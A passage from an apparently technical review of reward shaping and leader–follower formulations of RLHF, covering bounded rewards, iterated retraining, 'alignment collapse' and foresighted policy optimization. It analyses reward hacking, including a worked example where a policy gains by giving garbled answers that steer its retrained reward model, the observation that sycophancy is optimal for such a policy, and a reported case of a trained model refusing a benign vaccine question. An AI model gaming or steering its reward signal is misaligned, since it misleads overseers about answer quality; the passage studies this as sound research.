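The benefit in this example comes from the cap, and anticipating the policy's response adds little. A designer who capped the learned reward at 1 and lowered $\beta$ to 0.2 would get the same policy as with $B = 5$. The threshold does add a rule for where to put the cap, but that rule relies on the scores being right.

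Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect of bounds when they ran ARGS with Qwen3-8B at values of $1/\beta$ from 0.5 to 2. With the unshaped reward, the average score rose as the penalty weakened, but GPT-4's win–tie rate against the base model fell below 40%. Capping each token's reward at 5 or 2 lowered the score and raised the win–tie rate, and with a cap of 2 the hacking disappeared. Sharper thresholds always helped when $B$ was small, as the theory predicts. When $B$ was large, sharpening the thresholds raised the reward at first and then lowered it.

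### How far the comparison with β carries over

These tests also explain why Wang and colleagues didn't just lower $\beta$ for the unshaped reward. They tried several values and kept the one that worked best before reward hacking or incoherent text appeared, which was $\beta = 2$ for ARGS and about 0.67 for controlled decoding. They used the same $\beta$ for every method, so the unshaped baseline also had a carefully chosen penalty.

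But SRS had two more settings to tune, $B$ and $\alpha$, which both affect how strongly the reward steers the model. Wang and colleagues searched five values of $B$ and three of $\alpha$. Near the threshold, SRS multiplies differences in the original reward by $\alpha B/4$. With $B = 15$ and $\alpha = 2$, that is like dividing $\beta$ by 7.5, at least on prompts where the full bound applies. The tables report diversity and coherence rather than KL distance, so they don't show whether SRS found better policies at the same distance from the base model or moved further from it.

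The proof about equal distances doesn't settle the question for these experiments either, because it concerns a policy that samples complete answers with the exact closed-form probabilities. ARGS scores unfinished answers, and in these tests both methods always picked the token with the highest combined score. A bounded reward may suit that kind of follower better, even if it wouldn't help an ideal one.

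Wang and colleagues checked whether the gains held when one reward model guided the text and another scored it. With Skywork-Llama guiding and Skywork-Qwen scoring, SRS raised the reward from 3.20 to 3.40. With Skywork-Qwen guiding and an older model, UltraRM, scoring, the reward rose only from −4.58 to −4.52. Skywork-Qwen and UltraRM ranked 40% of answer pairs in opposite orders and gave the top score to the same answer out of ten for only 20% of prompts. The more the two models differ, the less a better response to the guiding model improves the score.

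SRS also held up when the researchers added random noise to the reward. In the same test, noise raised the unshaped method's reward on one dataset from 3.26 to 3.31. Noise shouldn't help, so differences of about 0.05 may well be chance. Most of the gains from SRS are two to five times that size.

A decisive test would compare SRS with the unshaped reward at the same KL distance from the base model and have people, or at least an unrelated reward model, judge the answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues provide a useful benchmark for this test, a way to estimate the best possible reward at each KL distance before any training, using about 1,000 base-model answers per prompt.

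A designer can also leave the reward alone and look for the best strength. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which uses answers with both a proxy score and a true score to find the strength at which true reward peaks. There is at most one such turning point if the true reward rises with the proxy score up to some point and then falls, which is the usual picture of reward hacking. They argue that this is so for any bounded true reward, but that can't hold in general, since a true reward that goes up and down repeatedly as the proxy score rises can produce several peaks. Even when there is only one peak, tuning the strength can only choose among the policies that the flawed reward produces, and in the example above the best of those is far worse than what a well-placed cap achieves.

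### Other ways to transform a reward

Researchers reshaped rewards before anyone framed the task as a Stackelberg game. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, subtract a reference score from the reward and take $\log\sigma$ of the result. The transformed reward rises almost linearly for answers well below the reference score and levels off above it, so the policy gains more from fixing poor answers than from improving good ones. The transformation also makes rewards easier to combine. If $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that an answer is good in some respect, then adding the logarithms for helpfulness and harmlessness multiplies the probabilities, so an answer has to be good in both respects to score well.

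This transformation has an upper bound but no lower one. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm and uses $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, which lies between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer to a reference answer. SRS has the same shape, but it computes the center of the curve from the policy's expected response.

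Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on several versions of the same reward. The table shows the trained models' length-adjusted win rates against the model before PPO training, as judged by another language model.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Min–max scaling | 67.0% |
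| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Clipping also limits the reward, but it failed completely, possibly because its limits followed the running mean. The upper limit could therefore rise as the policy learned to exploit the reward.

The unshaped reward did so badly partly because the KL penalty had a very low weight, 0.005. In a separate test, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward and improved the win rate, and Fu and colleagues note that a lower ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. The trade-off between bounds and $\beta$ thus also appears in actual training, and the table compares the sigmoid with a poorly tuned version of the unshaped reward.

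At a weight of 0.005, a bound of 1 would still let the ideal policy multiply an answer's odds by $e^{200}$. That is too loose to keep the policy in place, so the sigmoid must help by changing how training proceeds. Fu and colleagues point to the critic, the network PPO trains to predict future rewards, which becomes unstable when rewards grow large. The sigmoid made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic, and was less useful for one of the four base models. It also did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main advantage was keeping performance high for longer, which gave the designer more time to stop training.

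Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, choose the transformation based on how people will use the policy. Their designer wants to maximize the policy's win rate against the base model, minus the KL penalty. They first convert each answer's reward into a *calibrated reward*, the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. They found that reward models score different prompts very differently, and this calibration puts all prompts on the same scale.

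If the deployed system gives users a single sampled answer, the calibrated reward is optimal without further reshaping. A policy's win rate is its average calibrated reward, so the designer's objective is the same as the policy's, including the penalty, and the designer gains nothing by exaggerating the reward.

That changes if the system will generate several answers and keep the best one. The designer cares mainly about how often the policy produces an excellent answer, because the selection step will discard the mediocre ones. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the right reward for an answer is the rate at which the final win rate rises as the policy gives that answer more often. That rate depends on the rest of the policy, so the designer has to solve for the reward and the policy together. For the best of four answers, they find that $e^{10c}$ works almost as well as the exact solution,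 where $c$ is the calibrated reward. It gives differences near the top far more weight than differences in the middle. If an attacker will instead try four times and keep the most harmful answer, $-e^{-10c}$ works well, because it penalizes the worst answers most.

In tests with PaLM 2, a Google language model, these rewards raised best-of-four win rates by up to 3 percentage points for helpfulness and 8 for summarization over the best existing method. The gain against attackers who try repeatedly was up to 5 points. Balashankar and colleagues used a larger reward model as the judge. They compared the methods across a range of KL distances from the base model, so the gains don't come merely from moving further from it.

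## When the reward model is retrained: who leads and who follows

In most cases so far, the designer moves first and the policy responds. When a designer repeats RLHF with new comparisons, the reward model also responds to the policy, because the policy generated the answers that people compared. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) therefore treat the policy as the leader. They argue that training goes wrong because policy optimization ignores the policy's effect on the next reward model, and that anticipating this effect would produce a better-aligned policy.

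### Does an RLHF designer commit?

Within a single training run, the designer commits to a reward model, which stays frozen while PPO adjusts the policy to score higher on it. A designer who plans to refit the reward model afterwards has made no commitment beyond that run.

In the matrix game of the first section, the leader would have lost its advantage with such a plan, because the follower would have expected the switch. PPO, however, computes each update as if the current reward model were permanent, so the designer gets the benefit of commitment during the run and can still change the reward later.

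In ordinary iterated RLHF, the reward model and the policy are each updated in response to the other's last update. Neither is a leader in the full sense, because a leader's choice must take into account how the other side will respond, and neither update does this.

### Lotteries over reward models

The leader in the matrix game raised its payoff from 3 to 3.5 by committing to a lottery. A designer could similarly commit to using reward $r_1$ with probability $p$ and $r_2$ otherwise, with a fresh draw for every answer. The policy then maximizes

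$$p\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2\,] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the objective for the single reward $p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_2$, so the lottery and the average produce the same policy. If the designer instead draws one reward before training, the result is either the policy trained on $r_1$ or the one trained on $r_2$. The designer's expected utility is then an average of the two policies' utilities, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

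A lottery therefore helps only when the designer can't use the average as a reward. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, but the grader can only return 0 or 1. No fixed set of grades matches those values, but a grader that passes the middle answer half the time gives the policy exactly the right objective. The matrix game was similar, since the leader had two rows and no intermediate one.

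The argument depends on the policy maximizing expected reward. Methods that normalize rewards within a group of answers can respond differently to a lottery over rewards than to its average.

### Other ways to assign the roles

PARL makes the reward model the leader. STA-RLHF, which Jacob Makar-Limanov and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead makes the policy the leader and the reward model the follower. According to Gauthier and colleagues, STA-RLHF solves the game with nested gradient updates but doesn't derive how the policy's influence on the reward model affects the policy's own incentives.

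Other methods use the same vocabulary for games in which the reward model isn't a player. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (SLHF; Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), both players are policies. The leader writes an answer, and the follower sees it and tries to write one that people would prefer. The leader therefore learns to write answers that are hard to improve on. Because SLHF works with pairwise preferences instead of scores, it can handle a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single score per answer can represent. The leader gains nothing from randomizing because the follower sees the actual answer before responding.

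*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO), which trains the policy against the worst preference distribution within a distance $\epsilon$ of the estimated one. SGPO guarantees a regret of order $\epsilon$ within that range, and one version needs only about 2,000 human-labeled comparisons to start. It is closer to the max–min methods in the section on adversarial training than to retraining, because the opponent is a hypothetical error in the data.

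In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish such sequential games from games where both sides act in the same round, as when an attacker writes harmful prompts and a defender learns to resist them.

### A policy that anticipates retraining

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\nu$ the reward model's. Gauthier and colleagues assume that the designer refits the reward model completely after every change in the policy, so that $\nu^*(\theta)$ minimizes the training loss $L(\theta,\nu)$ on the policy's own answers. The policy, as leader, maximizes

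$$F(\theta) = J(\theta,\nu^*(\theta)), \qquad J(\theta,\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\nu(y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The parameters $\theta$ affect $F$ directly, through the answers the policy gives, and indirectly, through the reward model fitted to those answers. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{usual policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\nu^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\nu J}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

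The steering term becomes easier to interpret after three steps:

1. Only the reward part of $J$ depends on $\nu$, so $\nabla_\nu J$ is the average of $\nabla_\nu r_\nu(y)$ over the policy's answers. Call this average $\bar g$.
2. As in the derivation for PARL, but with the roles swapped, $d\nu^*/d\theta = -H^{-1}\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}L$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to $\nu$.
3. The policy affects the loss only by changing how often each answer appears in the data. If $\ell(y)$ is the loss on answer $y$, then $\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}L = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\nu\ell(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)^\top\big]$.

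Together these give

$$\text{steering term} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[s(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big], \qquad s(y) = -\,\bar g^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\nu\ell(y).$$

Apart from the KL penalty, the usual policy gradient has the same form, with $r(y)$ in place of $s(y)$. A policy that anticipates retraining therefore behaves as if its reward were $r(y)+s(y)$, which Gauthier and colleagues call the effective reward. Statisticians call the vector $-H^{-1}\nabla_\nu\ell(y)$ an influence function. It measures how the fitted parameters move when answer $y$ gets slightly more weight in the data. So $s(y)$ measures how much giving answer $y$ more often would raise the policy's average score after the refit.

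### Alignment collapse

Ordinary iterated RLHF leaves out the steering term. *Alignment collapse* can result, which is Gauthier and colleagues' term for a policy that exploits the reward model's errors round after round while retraining fails to correct the policy.

Retraining the reward model can fail even when the labels are accurate, though new data on an overrated answer should lower its score. One explanation is that by the time retraining has corrected one error, the policy is already exploiting a different one. Another is that the reward model is too simple to represent the truth, so it can score the policy's current answers correctly while misjudging every alternative.

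A linear case from the paper shows the second problem. The policy's answer is a vector $y$, the learned reward is $w^\top y$, and a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|y\|^2$ stands in for the KL penalty. The best response is $y = w/\beta$, which points in the same direction as $w$. Labels for that answer can change the length of $w$ but not its direction, so the reward model gets no information about other directions.

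Even if $w$ starts in the right direction, the policy goes too far. With the utility function and cost used in the paper's linear simulation, the ideal answer has length 3.46 and is worth 10. Ignoring weight decay, repeated retraining settles at a length of 4.99, where the answer is worth only about 5. The reward model scores this answer correctly, so further labels change nothing. But its slope is wrong, so it predicts that a longer answer would be better when in fact a shorter one would be.

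A policy that anticipated the refit would do much better here. The new reward model would assign the true value to whatever single answer the policy gave, so the policy's best choice would be a length of 3.35, worth 9.96.

### The proposed correction

Gauthier and colleagues propose *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), which adds the steering term back with an adjustable weight. Computing the exact term requires inverting the reward model's Hessian, so they also derive two versions that need less computation. For a reward model trained by squared error against the true utility $u$, the three forms are as follows.

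| Form | Correction added for answer $y$ | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $-\bar g^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\nu\ell(y)$ | Inverse Hessian and true utility |
| Relaxed | $-(r(y)-u(y))\,\lVert\nabla_\nu r(y)\rVert^2$ | True utility |
| Lookahead | $r_t(y) - r_{t-1}(y)$ | The two latest reward models |

The relaxed form replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and the average gradient $\bar g$ with the answer's own gradient. It estimates how training on an answer would change that answer's score and ignores the effect on other answers.

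The lookahead form does not require the true utility. One gradient step on answer $y$ changes its score by approximately the relaxed correction times the learning rate, so the designer can estimate the correction from the latest change in the score. If the last update lowered an answer's score, the policy treats that score as probably still too high. For pairwise comparisons, the designer instead uses the change in the predicted margin between the two answers.

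### When the correction points the right way

Whether foresight helps depends on how the reward model generalizes. Gauthier and colleagues describe a farsighted policy as self-correcting because it discounts answers that the reward model overrates. But the steering term, which raises the policy's future score, is derived without reference to the designer's interests. They acknowledge that an answer gets a bonus if giving it leads the reward model to overrate that answer, and they call sycophancy an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model.

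With squared error, the exact correction is

$$s(y) = -\big(r(y)-u(y)\big)\,k(y), \qquad k(y) = \bar g^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\nu r(y).$$

The factor $k(y)$ measures whether an upward correction to the score of answer $y$ also raises the policy's average score. If it is positive, overrated answers get a penalty and underrated ones a bonus, as intended. If it is negative, the penalty and bonus are swapped, and the policy gains by giving bad answers that the reward model overrates.

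In one case the exact correction is perfect. Suppose the reward model includes a freely adjustable constant, and the designer refits it fully by squared error to accurate utility labels on the policy's own answers. At the best fit, the slope with respect to the constant is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[u(y)].$$

This holds for every policy, however crude the rest of the reward model is. The farsighted policy's effective reward is then exactly the true utility $u$, and its objective is $u$ minus the KL penalty.

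Without the constant, anticipating how the policy will optimize can do serious harm. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by multiplying its tone, $+1$ for confident and $-1$ for hedged, by a fitted weight, and uses no other information about the answer. The policy can give one of three answers.

| Answer | Tone | True utility | Starting share | Learned reward | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
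| Confident | +1 | 0 | 80% | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Careful | −1 | 1 | 19% | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| Garbled | −1 | −10 | 1% | 0.09 | 6.14 |

The garbled answer has by far the highest effective reward. When people mark it down, the reward model learns that hedging is bad and confidence is good, which raises the score of the confident answers the policy mostly gives. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average score gives the garbled answer a quarter of the time and the confident one otherwise. The retrained reward model gives this policy an average score of 1.25, but the policy's true utility is −2.5.

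An ordinary policy that ignores retraining does better. With a very small KL penalty, it switches to hedged answers, keeps the original 19 to 1 odds between careful and garbled answers, and reaches a true utility of 0.45. If the reward model also had a constant, the farsighted policy would give the careful answer almost every time and reach a true utility close to 1.

RLHF is closer to the case without a constant, because Bradley–Terry comparisons can't determine one. If the designer compares the policy's answers with reference answers drawn from the starting shares, as in the pairwise version of the theory, the garbled answer still starts with an effective reward of about 2.9, against 0.3 for the careful one. The danger is smaller there, because a policy that gave only careful answers would score higher than any mix of confident and garbled ones, but the first steps of training would still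 favor the garbled answer most.

The relaxed correction gets this example right because it replaces $k(y)$ with $\|\nabla_\nu r(y)\|^2$, which is never negative. This removes the effect that made sabotage advantageous, so the approximation may be safer than the exact term. The exact term also has the right sign when, as in the linear case above, the policy gives nearly the same answer every time and $H$ is positive definite, because $\bar g$ is then almost equal to $\nabla_\nu r(y)$.

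The lookahead correction is in the right direction if the latest update moved the answer's score towards its true utility and the next update will continue that way. But an update can also move a score the wrong way through faulty generalization, for example when training on garbled hedging raises the score of confident answers. The lookahead form would then add to the error. All three forms treat the labels as correct, so if people reward flattery, the correction will favor it too.

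### Tests in simulation and on a language model

In their main simulation, Gauthier and colleagues used ten-dimensional answers and a true utility that peaks at a single point. The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The standard policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while the policy with the relaxed correction converged to it. The result held across five random seeds.

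The relaxed correction had access to the true utility, however. Adding it to the learned reward with weight $\lambda$ gives

$$r - \lambda\|\nabla_\nu r\|^2(r-u) = (1-c)\,r + c\,u, \qquad c = \lambda\|\nabla_\nu r\|^2,$$

which is a blend of the learned reward and the true one. A policy trained partly on the true utility should do better whether or not it anticipates anything, and the simulation doesn't separate the two explanations.

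When the reward model had 256 units per layer instead of 32, standard training largely avoided the collapse without any correction. With the smaller network, increasing the store of recent data from 1 to 500 samples didn't reliably help, but keeping all past data brought the policy close to the peak, in line with Wolf and colleagues' results.

The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. When Gauthier and colleagues checked the Hessian at 81 points during a simulation, it had a negative eigenvalue every time. They also found that replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix usually changed the direction of the correction very little, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

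They then trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt, the method picked one, and the policy was trained to imitate it. Standard training picked the answer with the highest learned reward, while FPO added one of its corrections before choosing. A frozen language model, the oracle, supplied the preferences for retraining only the reward model's last layer. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

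| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The larger gain is hard to attribute to foresight. Relaxed FPO used the oracle to judge all eight candidates, while standard training used it only to label the answer already chosen. A fairer baseline would have given standard training the same eight judgments.

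The choice of oracle complicates matters further, because the oracle was a frozen copy of the model that the policy started from and scored an answer by the probability it assigned to the words. Relaxed FPO therefore favored answers that were already likely under the starting model, which restrains a policy much as a KL penalty does. The rule for choosing answers otherwise had no such penalty. Some published examples also suggest that the relaxed version declined to answer more readily. Asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, it replied that it couldn't provide information, while the standard policy correctly answered that none do.

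Lookahead FPO is the better test because it didn't use the oracle to choose. Its estimate of whether the reward model was overconfident had the right sign for 93% of candidates, and the correction changed the choice in 45% of steps. But Lookahead FPO won only 41 more comparisons than it lost. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test gives 0.057. All the results come from one random seed, so they don't show how much the win rate would vary between training runs. The evidence that foresight improved this language model is weak.

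### Retraining compared with anticipating

The choice between retraining and anticipating arises wherever predictions change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it gives rise to. Retraining is a way to find such a model, and leaves it unchanged once found. A leader who anticipates the response looks instead for a *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself give rise to.

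One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a version with specific numbers, forecasting heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta$ makes the true probability $0.7+0.2\,\theta$. Retraining leads to $\theta=0.25$, where the forecast and the true probability are both 75%. A forecaster who minimizes squared error while anticipating the forecast's effect on the coin picks $\theta=0.33$, which makes the forecast 83% and the true probability about 77%. This forecast is further from the true probability, but its expected squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

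Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish two ways of lowering the loss. *Learning* fits the current data better, and *steering* changes the data so that they are easier to fit. PARL's preference for policies with easily ranked answers is steering by the reward model, and the garbled answers are steering by the policy. In both cases, looking ahead improves the leader's own objective, but the designer benefits only if that objective tracks the true utility.

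Retraining has its own weaknesses. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they generate never contradict them. The linear policy stuck at a length of 4.99 is an example. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) even gives a case in which the search for a stable model converges to one that maximizes the loss instead of minimizing it.

Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model if

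$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{L},$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, $m$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss's gradient changes with the data. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together when $\varepsilon$ is small. If the data shift abruptly, retraining can alternate between two models forever. In idealized RLHF, the policy's response to a change in reward is proportional to $1/\beta$, so a weak KL penalty makes the data more sensitive and convergence less likely. The theorem doesn't cover neural reward models, whose losses aren't strongly convex.

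### The slower player leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. Calling one side the leader in a diagram therefore doesn't give it the advantage of moving first. The paper studies a platform that classifies people who adapt to its decisions. If the platform changes its model once a year, people have time to find their best response, and the platform leads. If it retrains every few hours and people adapt once a week, the people lead, because the model fully adapts to each choice they make before they make the next. The paper cites ride-sharing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would raise fares.

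Following can be better for both sides. In one of their examples, a platform predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can shift their features by up to 2 units to raise their predicted outcome. The results below are for true coefficients of length 1.

| Who leads | Platform's loss above unavoidable noise | People's gain in predicted outcome | Size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2 |
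| People | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |

When the people lead, they limit their own manipulation because changing their features more would make the platform rely on those features less. The linear policy that anticipated retraining stopped near the ideal length for a similar reason. This isn't a general rule, and in other games either side may prefer to lead.

By this standard, the reward model usually leads in RLHF, because the policy takes many steps between refits and has time to approach a best response. Gauthier and colleagues justify making the policy the leader by assuming that the reward model trains almost to convergence between policy updates. But in their ten-dimensional simulation the policy took 15 steps before each reward-model update, and in their language-model experiment the two updated equally often. The foresight in FPO therefore comes from the term they added rather than from the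 timing of the updates.

Being slower isn't enough to make the policy a leader either. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the slower side learns from what happens after the other side has reacted, and PPO with a frozen reward model doesn't use that outcome. A training process could use it, for example by running several policies through many rounds of retraining and keeping those with the highest final scores. This could select for steering even without a steering term. The designer would then have made the policy a leader, and whether that helped would depend on how closely the final scores tracked the true utility.
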